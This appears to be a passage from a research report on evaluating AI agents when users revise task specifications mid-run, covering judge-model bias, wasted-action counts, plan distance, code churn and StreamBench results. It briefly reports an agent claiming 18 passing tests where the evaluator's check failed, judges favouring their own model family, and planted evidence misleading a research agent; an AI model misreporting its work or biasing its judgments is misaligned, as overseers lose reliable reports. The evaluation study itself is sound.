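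A lower score does not prove that the agent obeyed a decoy. Zhang and colleagues warn that an evaluator has to inspect the run and its output before blaming a particular outdated instruction. In the failed runs they inspected, agents had often correctly left out the deleted requirement. In function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. An evaluator could test for obedience more directly by also grading each output against the specification with the decoy still in force. If an output passes that test but fails against the revised specification, this is strong evidence that the agent followed the withdrawn instruction.

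The user's closing message can also undermine the test by repeating the final requirements. In 100 tasks where an agent used live tools, the average partial-credit score was 0.697 when the user stated the final requirements directly and 0.594 when the agent had to work them out from the conversation. When the simulated user repeated the final requirements at the end, the score rose to 0.720 and the gap disappeared. The share of tasks with full credit was 19% in all three cases, so counting only those tasks would have missed the effect.

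### Checking that valid work survives

An agent can satisfy a revision but damage something else in the process. The existing tests may not detect the damage, because their writers had no reason to test work that didn't exist yet.

Huang and colleagues found an example in SWE-Shift, their benchmark for coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had to change Django, a web framework, so that two matching database operations would cancel out. During the run, a collaborator added a rule that controls when such operations may be combined. The agent used the rule at first, then replaced it with a direct comparison. All 39 original tests passed, but a separate preservation check failed because the collaborator's rule was gone.

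SWE-Shift counts a run as successful only if it passes every applicable check:

success = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Each v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Depending on the scenario, the checks cover:

- whether the current task works
- whether valid behaviour and data survive
- whether the agent caused any prohibited effects
- whether it followed the current version of the goal
- whether it looked at the current state before making changes
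- whether it carried out any necessary recovery steps in the right order and verified the result
- whether it stayed within its token budget and the limits on what it could see.

Two other cases show why compensation needs to be checked separately from the rest of the work. In tasks based on the Astropy and Bytes code libraries, a cancellation arrived after an external action had taken effect. The agent compensated for the action both times, and the external records showed that the compensation had worked. Both runs still failed, partly because the workspace files were not in the required state. An evaluator who checked only the external records would have passed the compensation and missed the problem in the files.

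Some of these checks concern procedure more than output. In a task based on the scikit-learn library, the agent's code passed the original task checks, but the run failed because the agent didn't consult the current requirements again after editing and because its edits went beyond the permitted scope. Wanting an agent to verify its final edits is reasonable, but these checks make SWE-Shift's success rate stricter than a measure of output quality. Comparing it directly with DynaRev's strict success would therefore be misleading.

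Preservation checks can be wrong, for instance by rejecting a valid solution that the evaluator didn't expect. Huang and colleagues tested each scenario's checks before using them. The checks had to accept a reference solution and a second valid solution that behaved differently. They also had to reject several deliberately faulty solutions and one that ignored the change.

### The judge model as a measuring instrument

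Programs can't check everything, so many benchmarks use a judge model for part of the scoring. In StreamBench, the judge rates the whole result from 1 to 5 based on both the agent's report and the effects of its actions, such as the text of emails and the amounts of payments. The effects matter because an agent's report can be wrong. In one SWE-Shift run, the agent reported 18 passing tests at the end, but the task failed the evaluator's own check.

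A judge can also be wrong, and its errors affect the two DynaRev scores differently. Suppose an agent has met all seven constraints of a task, and the judge has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The average share falls by only 3 points. But if the errors are independent, the agent loses strict success in 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%, of such tasks.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people on pairs of answers to general prompts. Two people agreed on which answer was better, or that they were tied, for 266 of 400 pairs. On those 266, the judges' combined verdict matched the people's 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always choosing the most common label. This is a reason to check judges against people, but it isn't an estimate for current benchmarks, because the judges were older open-weight models and choosing the better of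 two answers is often harder than checking a constraint such as whether a hotel offers breakfast. The human check of DynaRev described earlier covered the timing of revisions, not the accuracy of the judge's verdicts on constraints.

In the same study, Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, and the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Random guessing would produce a reversal about half the time, so the judges must have systematically preferred a position. Ratings of a single result don't have this problem.

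Judges with a detailed rubric can score much more consistently. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared judges based on two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average scores were between 0.86 and 0.89. Judges based on the same model differed by 0.021 on average, and judges based on different models by 0.039.

StreamBench scored each run three times and averaged the results. If the scoring errors are independent, averaging divides their typical size by √3, or about 1.7, but it doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time.

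A lenient judge accepts requirements that the agent hasn't met, which can be hard to see in an overall rating. StreamBench runs that ignored an added requirement still averaged 3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for runs that had it from the start. The 3.19 may reflect leniency or fair credit for the rest of the work. Scoring outputs with known failures would help distinguish the two.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured LLM judges' leniency toward their own outputs, using criteria with objectively correct verdicts. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to overrate its own outputs than those of unrelated models. This ratio doesn't show how often GPT-5 was too lenient overall.

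### Preference for the judge's own family

Several benchmarks use a judge that is related to a tested agent. In DynaRev, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is both the judge and one of the five agents, and it has the highest strict success. The result may be fair, since DeepSeek leads Gemini by only 0.6 points and trails it on the share of constraints met, but other research gives reasons to check the result.

Measuring family preference is harder than it seems, because a judge may favour its own family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues show how large this error can be. If they compared how each judge treated its own family and other families, Qwen looked strongly biased, with a gap of 16.0 points, and Yi looked unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge:

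preference = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

By this measure, Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own families by 7.6 points, compared with an average of 6.7 points across the four families. Controlling for people's verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that predictability caused the bias.

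Other studies have found mixed evidence that LLM judges favor their own model family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own family's answers to medical questions 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. This report calculates, from the paper's printed averages, a mean of 0.869 when the judge and the answer came from the same family and 0.874 when they came from different ones. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out the bias in general, since it included only one model from each family.

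Researchers have tested several remedies:

- **Using a rubric.** This may help, but it isn't enough. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found less bias with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons, but not necessarily less than with direct ratings. Bias was slightly higher when the judge saw one criterion at a time than when it saw all of them together, which is a possible drawback of checking requirements separately.
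- **Removing the rubric.** The criteria themselves might favour a judge's own style. But when *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested judges without any criteria, seven of eight still favoured their own answers.
- **Combining judges from different families.** A committee of five families reduced the bias in the study of rubric-based evaluation. The mix matters: Awuni and colleagues found that changing the composition of the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.
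- **Judging both orders.** This cancels a simple preference for the first or second answer. However, every reversed verdict becomes a tie, so the evaluator also loses any real information about which answer was better.
- **Changing the answers or the judge's training.** *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference through the style of the responses and the data used in the judge's later training.

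A judge's bias towards a model's writing matters less when an evaluator compares two methods of handling a specification change using the same agent model and judge, because it affects both methods. It matters more in comparisons across model families, where it can favour one side. The safest remedy is to leave as little as possible to the judge. A program can confirm that an email went to the right address or that a booking is for the right date, whichever model did the work.

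### Full scores after an irreversible action

Suppose the agent has already made the final payment for the indoor dinner when the user asks for a barbecue. Under the Irreversibility Cost Principle of Zhai and colleagues, the agent can no longer satisfy the user fully, but it might still get 5 out of 5 or pass every check. There are several possible explanations:

- The checks don't cover the payment. For example, they may confirm only that the agent has arranged an outdoor barbecue for the right guests.
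- The judge overlooked the payment or decided that it didn't matter.
- The payment was in fact compensable, perhaps because the venue offered an acceptable refund.
- The evaluator is scoring the agent against the best result that was still possible, so a full score means that it did as well as it could.

The last meaning is reasonable, but the evaluator has to state it. In the notation used earlier, Q is the agent's actual score and V(s) is the best score still possible at the change point. Suppose the payment limits V(s) to 0.8. An agent that arranges the barbecue, tells the user about the payment and does everything else correctly gets Q = 0.8. An agent that ignores the revision gets Q = 0.2. As fractions of V(s), their scores are 1 and 0.25. Strict success would be zero for both, so it wouldn't show that the first agent handled the revision carefully and the second ignored it.

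A relative score also has a weakness when the agent's earlier choices affect V(s). An agent that pays for everything as early as possible leaves little that it can still fix, so it can earn a full relative score by doing very little after the change. An agent that waits to pay has more to fix and so more chances to lose points, even though its user ends up better off. Reporting Q alongside the relative score would reveal this.

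## Counting wasted actions

In the event-planning example, the agent has taken nine actions when the user asks for a barbecue. The request makes four of them useless: the two searches for indoor venues, the draft plan and the emailed proposal. The main definition that Zhai and colleagues use in StreamBench counts the actions that the system discards, which may be more or fewer than those the revision made useless. By this definition, repairing the work wastes one action and restarting wastes all nine.

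Other evaluators count corrections, duplicate calls, rewritten lines of code, extra actions compared with another run, or the turns an agent takes to respond. The same runs can rank differently depending on which of these is counted, so a figure for "waste" is hard to interpret without its definition.

### Discarded actions and corrections

In StreamBench's main results, a wasted action is one that the agent carried out before the revision and the system later discarded. A second count covers actions that compensate for earlier ones or exactly undo them. In the event-planning example, a repair needs one such action, the correction email, while a restart needs four because it also deletes the three drafts.

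The repair wastes only one action because the method checks only compensable and irreversible actions against the revised specification. It finds the earliest one that conflicts, here the email at step 9, and discards that action and everything after it. It keeps steps 1 to 8, including the venue searches and the draft plan, although those are no use for a barbecue. If the revision had arrived three steps later, the method would have discarded the three extra steps too, even if some were still valid.

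Zhai and colleagues define wasted actions inconsistently. An appendix also counts actions that violate the revised specification as wasted. Under that definition, an agent that ignores the barbecue and books an indoor venue has wasted the booking, but the reported average waste for ignoring the revision is zero. Another appendix equates the waste from restarting with the number of earlier actions that were hard to undo. That number is one for the event-planning run, but in the paper's description of the run, the restart discards nine actions, and the reported waste is 17. StreamBench's waste figures are therefore better evidence of large differences between methods than of exact amounts.

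### Extra actions compared with a full-information run

An evaluator can compare the lengths of two runs instead of labelling individual actions. If an agent needs 15 actions when it knows about a requirement from the start and 20 when it learns of it halfway, the late revision added 5 actions. InterruptBench reports differences in actions and in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

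The table applies several counts to the event-planning example. The figures are this report's own and rest on the following assumptions. The full-information run takes the 15 planned steps, and every run finishes. The repairing agent immediately sends a correction, searches twice for outdoor sites, edits the plan and sends a new proposal. The restarting agent undoes its work and repeats all nine preparatory steps for the barbecue. The continuing agent searches for outdoor sites but doesn't change the old plan or proposal.

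| Count | Ignore | Continue | Repair | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions that the revision made useless | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier actions discarded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Compensating and undoing actions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Repeats of work that was still valid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total actions | 15 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| Extra actions over the full-information run | 0 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

Continuing takes fewer extra actions than repairing, but only because the agent skips three required steps: correcting the email, rewriting the plan and sending a new proposal. Comparing run lengths is fair only when the runs reach equally good results.

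The baseline also has to be reliable. If the full-information run takes unnecessary actions, the calculated number of wasted actions can even be negative, so it is better to average several runs of each kind.

### Unavoidable, avoidable and repeated waste

The 13 extra actions of the restart have different causes, and a better handling method could remove only some of them. The following division is this report's own:

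- **Unavoidable waste** consists of the earlier actions that the revision made useless and the corrections they require. In the example, this is four actions and one correction email.
- **Avoidable waste** is still-valid work that the system throws away, along with any unnecessary undoing. The restart throws away five valid actions: the searches for dates, diets and caterers, the budget and the guest list. It also spends three actions deleting drafts, none of which the repair needs to delete.
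- **Repeated waste** consists of actions that redo work that was still valid. The restarting agent has five of these.

The repair's five extra actions are all unavoidable. The restart's 13 extra actions are those five plus three deletions and five repeats. This total excludes the five valid actions that the restart discarded, because the repeats redo them and including both would count the same loss twice.

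Recording both discarded and repeated work is still useful because an agent may discard work and never redo it. A run that stops early, as the restart by Zhai and colleagues did at its step limit, can have little repeated work because the agent never got far enough to redo it.

"Unavoidable" here means unavoidable once the revision has arrived, since a more cautious agent might not have sent the proposal yet.

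The choice of count also changes how much better repairing looks than restarting. In the example, restarting discards nine times as many actions as repairing but uses 2.6 times as many extra actions. StreamBench's headline result is that its repair method wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than restarting, which is a ratio of discarded actions.

### Plan distance

Comparing old and new plans is an older idea from automated planning, which studies programs that find sequences of actions to reach a formally stated goal. When the goal or the world changes, the program needs a new plan. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued that the new plan should stay close to the old one. They found that adapting the existing plan preserved more of it than planning from scratch, and could also be more efficient.

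Their measure of distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ is:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

The first term is the number of actions in the old plan but not the new one, and the second is the number in the new plan but not the old one. Replacing "book the indoor venue" with "book the outdoor site" therefore adds 2 to the distance.

If the agent hasn't booked anything yet, that replacement wastes no work. Plan distance covers planned actions as well as completed ones, so it isn't a count of wasted actions. The first term comes closer. Applied only to completed actions, it counts those missing from the new plan. For the restart, that gives the four useless actions, not all nine that the system discarded.

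Plan distance can also miss waste. The restarting agent searches for guests' free dates twice, but the search adds nothing to the distance because it appears in both the old plan and the new one. An agent that ignores the revision gets a perfect distance of zero because its plan doesn't change.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, criticised the measure for leaving out the order of actions and their results. The plans "A, then B" and "B, then A" have a distance of zero, but asking for approval and then sending an email is very different from sending it and then asking. Their alternative is:

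proximity = 1 − α × (plan difference) − (1 − α) × (state difference)

The plan difference is the share of actions across both plans that fall outside the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order. For "A, then B" and "B, then A", it is 2/4, or 0.5. The state difference is the share of facts that differ between the expected final states. The weight α, normally 0.5, sets the balance between the two differences.

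When the user has changed the goal, it would make more sense for the second part to compare the new final state with the result of a successful full-information run than with the old final state. A barbecue should leave the world in a different state from an indoor dinner, so comparing the new state with the old one would penalise the agent for doing what the user asked.

Staying close to the old plan also doesn't guarantee less disruption. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, generated 48 warehouse problems in which packages fell off their carriers or carriers broke down. They had a planner optimise for speed, for similarity to the old plan, or for keeping commitments to other agents. Planning from scratch was by far the fastest. Optimising for similarity kept the most actions but generally broke the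 most commitments, partly because the few actions that changed could be ones that other agents relied on. An agent planning an event could likewise change only the date and still disrupt guests who had already arranged to travel.

### Duplicate calls and turns until recovery

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure both waste and recovery. It has 315 customer-service tasks, with 50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail. In each task, a simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as unlocking a bank card and then disputing a charge. The main models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

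Many of these goal changes are closer to follow-up requests than to revisions. The customer may move on after the agent has helped with the first problem, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. If the customer then disputes a charge, having unlocked their card earlier is still useful. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the agent can follow the customer from one request to the next.

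Rana and colleagues count a tool call as redundant if it exactly repeats another call within three turns, or if the agent makes more than two calls to the same function. An appendix describes the second condition as a check for inefficient batches within a turn. The redundancy rate is the share of all calls that meet either condition. On the newly written tasks, GPT-4o's rate was 89.1% in the retail domain (591 of 663 calls) and 13.5% in the airline domain (339 of 2,503).

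The retail figure probably counts many necessary calls as redundant. Exact repeats account for 57.8 percentage points, and the limit on calls to one function accounts for the other 31.4. A customer may well have three orders, and looking up each one once isn't repetition. The rule also leaves only 72 non-redundant calls for 50 recorded changes of goal, or about 1.4 per change by this report's calculation, although finding a customer, finding an order and changing it already takes three calls.

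The gap also depends on the choice of tasks. On tasks adapted from an older benchmark, GPT-4o's rates were 70.2% in retail and 36.6% in airline, so the gap was less than half as large.

The rule would work badly for the event planner. Suppose the agent sends its five searches in one batch through the same search function, starting with the two for indoor venues. If each call beyond the second counts as redundant, the rule flags the searches for dates, diets and caterers, which stay useful, and passes the two venue searches, which don't. If the agent restarts, it repeats the useful searches exactly, but probably too many turns later for the rule to apply.

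Rana and colleagues also measure how quickly the agent recovers from a change of goal. They count the turns until it acknowledges the new goal, until it first calls a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. If the customer changes the goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the counts are 2, 3 and 5.

The "recovery rate", however, uses only the first event. An agent counts as recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, whether or not it calls the right tool or achieves the goal. An agent that answers "Of course, a barbecue" and then books an indoor venue would count as recovered.

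In practice, the rate mostly measures how rarely an agent transfers the customer. GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the goal changes in the new airline tasks and transferred the customer in the other 7.8%. The two rates also add up to 100% in three of the other four task sets, so it almost never failed to acknowledge a change in those sets. A transfer isn't always a mistake. In an example run from Rana and colleagues, GPT-4o transferred a customer who had asked about wire-transfer limits, which it had no tool to look up.

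The delays are more informative, but they measure time more than waste. An agent may take ten unnecessary actions in one turn, or spend three turns asking sensible questions. Averaging the delays also requires care, because an agent that never achieves the new goal has an infinite delay. If the evaluator excludes those cases, a model that rarely succeeds but does so quickly will look better than one that succeeds more often but more slowly.

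### Extra edits to code

For coding agents, an evaluator can count changed lines instead of actions. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapts 75 coding tasks so that a simulated developer starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals the requirements gradually. The agent saves its code after each round of feedback.

Let cₜ be the number of lines added plus the number deleted in version t, and let f be the number of changed lines when the final code is compared directly with the starting code. The extra editing, called churn overhead, is:

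churn overhead = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T − f) / f

Suppose the agent first adds 100 lines, then deletes 40 of them and adds 60 others. It has changed 200 lines, but the final code differs from the starting code by only 120. The overhead is (200 − 120) / 120, or 67%. Each of the 40 deleted lines counts twice, as an addition and as a deletion.

Raghavendra and colleagues also calculate the share of all changes that came after the first version:

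late change share = (c₂ + … + c_T) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T)

The late change share is 50% in the example. It is a poor measure of waste because it also includes new code that the developer has just asked for. If the agent had kept its first 100 lines and added 60, its late change share would be 37.5%, even though its churn overhead would be zero.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest median churn overhead of the five models by a clear margin. But an agent can also keep its overhead low by stopping early. In most trials, Kimi K2.6 submitted its work after the developer's first correction, so it had fewer chances to rewrite anything. Some rewriting is also unavoidable because the developer deliberately holds back requirements, and the formula does not separate this rewriting from the rest.

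Agents can also rewrite a great deal of code when the requirements stay the same. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five models small Java programs that were already fairly clean. Over ten turns, a simulated developer kept asking for more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). All five models kept editing after the first pass, though that pass brought most of the improvement in quality. In the most extreme case, the edits added up to 31 times the size of the original program before a turn passed without any.

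The developer asked for these edits, so the study doesn't show how much agents rewrite unprompted. It does show that high churn alone doesn't prove that a revision invalidated earlier work. An evaluator could run the same task with messages that change no requirement and subtract that run's churn. The two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable because Jiang and colleagues divide by the size of the starting code, while Raghavendra and colleagues divide by the size of the final change.

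Jiang and colleagues also count classes and methods that the agent creates and later removes, and ones that it removes and later restores. These patterns don't show up in line totals. The second is closer to repeated waste, and the event planner does something similar when it restarts, deletes a valid budget and then drafts it again.

### Cases that are hard to count

A search can still be informative after a change in the specification makes it obsolete. The search for indoor venues may have turned up one with a garden, or shown the agent what venues in the area cost. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to make fewer tool calls, treats a call as removable if the evidence for the final answer remains intact without it. By that test, the search was useful if the barbecue plan relies on something the agent learned from it. The test is laborious to apply because someone has to trace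 where each fact in the result came from.

*LAMB* (2026), a study of agents in long tasks, judges an action only by what the agent knew before taking it. By that standard, none of the event planner's first nine actions would be redundant, since it had no way to know about the barbecue. An evaluator can count the indoor searches as wasted because the user changed their mind, without marking the agent down for them.

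Suppose the agent's draft plan has 100 lines and the agent reuses the 60 that also suit a barbecue. An evaluator who only counts actions has to treat the draft as either wholly wasted or not wasted at all, whereas comparing the two versions would show that 40 lines were lost. But if the agent deletes the file and writes the same 60 lines again, the comparison still shows only 40 lines lost, even though the agent wrote the other 60 twice. The evaluator therefore needs both the files and the record of actions.

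**One large action against ten small ones.** An agent can send ten invitations with ten calls or with one bulk call. If the user then cancels the event, the first agent has wasted ten actions and the second has wasted one, but both have ten people to write to. The cost formula of Zhai and colleagues allows for this:

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of discarded work

Wasted actions can be weighted by any quantity that adds up, such as minutes or money, but StreamBench's reported counts weight every action equally. Reporting time or money alongside the counts would show whether a wasted action was a quick file read or an hour of computation.

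A similar problem arises when evaluators count how many runs contain waste, because the count ignores how much each run wastes. *AgentLens* (2026) divides successful coding runs into "ideal" and "lucky" ones. Blind retries were more common in the ideal runs (44.5%, compared with 39.3% of the lucky ones), but where they occurred, they wasted far fewer steps (2.7, compared with 11.4).

The continuing agent's waste count is zero because it never deals with the indoor proposal, but it leaves an outdated email uncorrected. The missing correction should lower the quality score and also appear beside the waste count as an outstanding correction. In the example, the continuing agent has one outstanding correction and the repairing agent has none.

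A restart can cause an external effect to happen twice. If it sends the same proposal again, the recipients get two emails and may wonder which one is current. The second email is repeated waste, and it may also need a correction. The harness may be at fault rather than the model. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five agent frameworks resume a run after an interruption or crash, using fixed programs without a language model. One requirement was that each external effect happen at most once, however often the run stops and resumes.

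Several agent frameworks repeated actions when they resumed a run. CrewAI reran completed steps when it restored a saved run, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph repeated recorded work after a forced shutdown. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, the action waiting for approval usually ran once per process. Counting these repeats as the model's wasted actions would wrongly attribute framework errors to the model.

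### Who decides, and how to check

In StreamBench's repair method, a language model checks whether an earlier action conflicts with the revision. If it misses the conflict in the indoor proposal, the system discards nothing and records no waste, so a mistake can make the method look more efficient. Restarting doesn't have this problem, because the harness discards everything, whether or not it conflicts with the revision.

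AgentChangeBench counts duplicate calls by a fixed rule, but uses a language model to find each change of goal and the agent's acknowledgement in the transcript. SWE-INTERACT calculates churn just by comparing files. CARE-PO uses a judge model, which classed 68.0% of the calls in 221 runs as removable. Those runs came from GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with tools, and their requirements did not change. Much of the waste in a revised run may therefore be unrelated to the revision. Forking the run, as SWE-Shift does, and counting removable actions in both copies would show how much waste the revision added.

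An audit could begin by having two people label the same sample of actions as useless, still valid or partly reused, without knowing which handling method produced each run. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague. If they agree with each other but not with the judge model, the judge model's labels are wrong.

A removal test is another way to check the labels. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) does this for written reasoning. It takes reasoning that led to a correct answer, cuts steps off the end, and makes the model answer from what remains. The redundant share is the largest share of the reasoning that can be cut from the end with the model still answering correctly. For a tool call, an evaluator could restore the state at the change point, remove the call's result from the agent's context and let the agent finish. If the agent does just as well without the result over several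 attempts, and without having to repeat the call, the result was probably no longer needed.

Removing one action at a time can overcount wasted actions. If two searches returned the same list of caterers, the agent needs only one of them, but removing each separately makes both look unnecessary. The evaluator should remove all the apparently useless actions together before counting them all as wasted. Editing the context is not enough for actions such as sending emails, because their effects on the outside world remain.

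An evaluator can test the counting method on cases built to have a known answer. A revision that only confirms the existing requirements should make no earlier action count as wasted, and a restart that repeats a known number of searches should add exactly that number to the count. For external effects, the evaluator needs a record outside the agent's own log. Khan checked some of the tests against a separate file that recorded each effect as it happened. In the event-planning example, the evaluator could use the mail server's record. If the agent's log contains one proposal but the server delivered two, the count should be two.

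## Experiments on continuing, repairing and restarting

StreamBench and DynaRev both directly compare ways of handling a specification change. In StreamBench, agents that restarted produced better results than agents that continued, but in DynaRev they produced worse results. StreamBench also tests a repair rule with a proof of optimality.

### The repair rule

Zhai and colleagues call their repair method the Revision Absorber. It does nothing until a revision arrives. Then it takes these steps:

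1. It goes through the agent's past actions from first to last, skipping any that are read-only or exactly undoable. For each of the others, a language model decides whether the action is still acceptable under the revised specification. The search stops at the first action that isn't.
2. It sets the rollback point just before that action.
3. It goes through every action after the rollback point, reversing the exactly undoable ones and compensating for the compensable ones. For irreversible actions, it calls a fallback procedure.
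4. It cuts the agent's context back to the rollback point.
5. The agent makes a new plan from the shortened context, the current state of the outside world and the revised specification.

In the event-planning example, repairing means discarding only the emailed proposal, sending a correction and letting the agent plan the barbecue. If the model finds no conflict, the method discards nothing, and repairing is the same as continuing.

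Step 3 compensates for the oldest action first, whereas a saga starts with the newest. The order matters when a later action depends on an earlier one. If the agent created a folder and then saved a file in it, deleting the folder first may fail because it isn't empty. The order made little difference on StreamBench, where the rule usually had only one action to compensate for.

### What the optimality theorem proves

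Suppose the agent keeps its first k actions and discards the rest. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues identifies the k with the lowest adaptation cost, which is the cost of compensation plus the cost of the discarded work. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The first k actions are compatible with the revised specification if and only if every compensable or irreversible action among them is.
2. Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
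3. Rolling back further never reduces the cost of the discarded work.

Let b be the position of the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revision. The first assumption implies that the agent can keep any number of actions up to b − 1 but can't keep action b. The other two imply that keeping more actions never takes more work. Keeping k = b − 1 actions therefore takes the least work, and this is the rollback point that the repair rule uses.

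The proof is valid, but it only compares methods that discard everything after a single point. Suppose the user asks for the barbecue two steps later, after the agent has also booked a photographer and asked the guests about parking. Both of these steps are still useful, but under the repair rule the agent discards steps 9 to 11, so it has to cancel the photographer, perhaps for a fee, and then book one again. Correcting only the proposal would avoid the repeated work and any cancellation fee. The theorem doesn't cover this option, because no single value of k describes it.

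Other researchers have built more selective methods for a related problem, in which the agent's information turns out to be wrong. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces which steps a faulty memory may have affected, keeps those that have independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the answer. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for agents that write research reports. It records which claims, plans and drafts depend on which evidence. When new evidence undermines a claim, the system retracts it and marks the work that relied on it as outdated, but keeps findings with other support. However, outdated work can remain if the record is missing a link.

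The first assumption also implies that searches and drafts never conflict with a revision, but in the example, the draft plan for an indoor dinner clearly does. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption a reasonable approximation and argue that the model's compatibility check handles exceptions implicitly. However, the rule never applies that check to searches or drafts. The agent may notice the outdated draft when it makes its new plan, but the rule doesn't require it to.

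Some evidence suggests that material from read-only steps can mislead an agent. Abaskohi and colleagues planted evidence at the start of research runs by a GPT-4o agent. When the evidence was contradictory, the agent accepted the planted position without independent support from the web in 61.8% of runs. On one of the two benchmarks, the share of expected findings in its reports fell from 16.2% to 13.5%. Planted evidence is probably more harmful than an outdated venue search, so these results don't establish how large the problem is after a revision.

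In one of StreamBench's tool mixes, every tool is read-only or exactly undoable, so the repair rule never finds a conflict and should behave exactly like continuing. Both methods scored 3.70 out of 5. Restarting, which also discards the old drafts, scored 3.93. The difference is small but consistent with outdated drafts hindering the agent.

Zhai and colleagues also derive a corollary that is wrong as stated. They conclude that a run of n actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs, where ρ is the share of available tools that are read-only or exactly undoable. This assumes that the agent uses every tool equally often. In their barbecue run, ρ is 0.25 and the agent has taken nine actions, so the bound is 6.75, but only one action, the email, has an unavoidable cost. The number depends on which actions the agent has taken and which of them conflict with the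 revision, not on the tools available.

### StreamBench's main results

StreamBench's three scenarios take 13 to 15 steps each and use only simulated tools. Zhai and colleagues ran each scenario with the five kinds of revision described earlier and with four mixes of tools. In these mixes, 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the tools were read-only or could be undone exactly. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. They tested seven methods of handling revisions, with 144 runs each and 1,008 in total.

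Two of the methods imitate existing systems. One saves a checkpoint every five steps and rolls back to one of them. The other, modelled on the interrupt feature of the agent framework LangGraph, rolls back to the first compensable action, even if that action does not conflict with the revision.

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Earlier actions discarded | Compensating and undoing actions | Total steps |
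|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 |
| Repair | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 |
| Checkpoint every five steps | 2.96 | 3.35 | 2.26 | 28.0 |
| LangGraph-style interrupt | 2.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 29.4 |
| Continue | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 |
| Ignore | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 |

Repairing and restarting produced results of similar quality, but repairing discarded far fewer actions. Zhai and colleagues report that repairing closes about 60% of the quality gap between ignoring the revision and knowing about it from the start. By this report's calculation, continuing closes 44% of that gap, so most of the improvement comes from telling the agent about the revision and a smaller part from rolling back and compensating.

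Restarting discarded 14.6 times as many actions as repairing but took only 2.6 more steps. Compared with the full-information run, repairing took 9.6 extra steps and restarting took 12.2, or 1.3 times as many (this report's calculation). Repairing also used 17% more tokens than restarting, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000.

One possible reason is that the agents made little use of the work they kept. When the revision arrived after about 9 actions, a repairing agent took about 19 more to finish, even though it still had its searches and drafts. That is slightly more than the 18 actions an agent with full information needed for the whole task. The theorem doesn't cover this because its cost formula leaves out the work needed to finish the task after the rollback.

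Comparing the LangGraph-style method with the repair rule gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. By design, every StreamBench revision arrives just after the first compensable (hard-to-undo) action and contradicts it, so both methods should roll back to that action. But their scores differ by 0.17, more than the difference between repairing and restarting. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the LangGraph-style method rolling back too far when a revision doesn't conflict with earlier work. If that were the cause, the method should have discarded more actions than the repair rule, but it discarded slightly fewer. Chance or an undescribed difference between the two programs seems more likely.

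### Results by kind of revision

The best method depended on what the user changed. The table shows average quality for each kind of revision.

| Kind | Full information | Repair | Restart | Continue | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3.94 | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.63 | 3.19 |
| Narrowing | 3.33 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| Replacement | 3.68 | 2.93 | 3.08 | 2.72 | 1.50 |
| Withdrawal | 4.94 | 2.94 | 3.46 | 2.80 | 2.06 |
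| Change of priority | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.22 | 2.93 | 1.07 |

When the user added a requirement, continuing did as well as repairing, and restarting did worse than both. This makes sense because an addition leaves most earlier work valid. For example, if the user also wants to invite the marketing team, the agent can send another invitation without revisiting its earlier steps.

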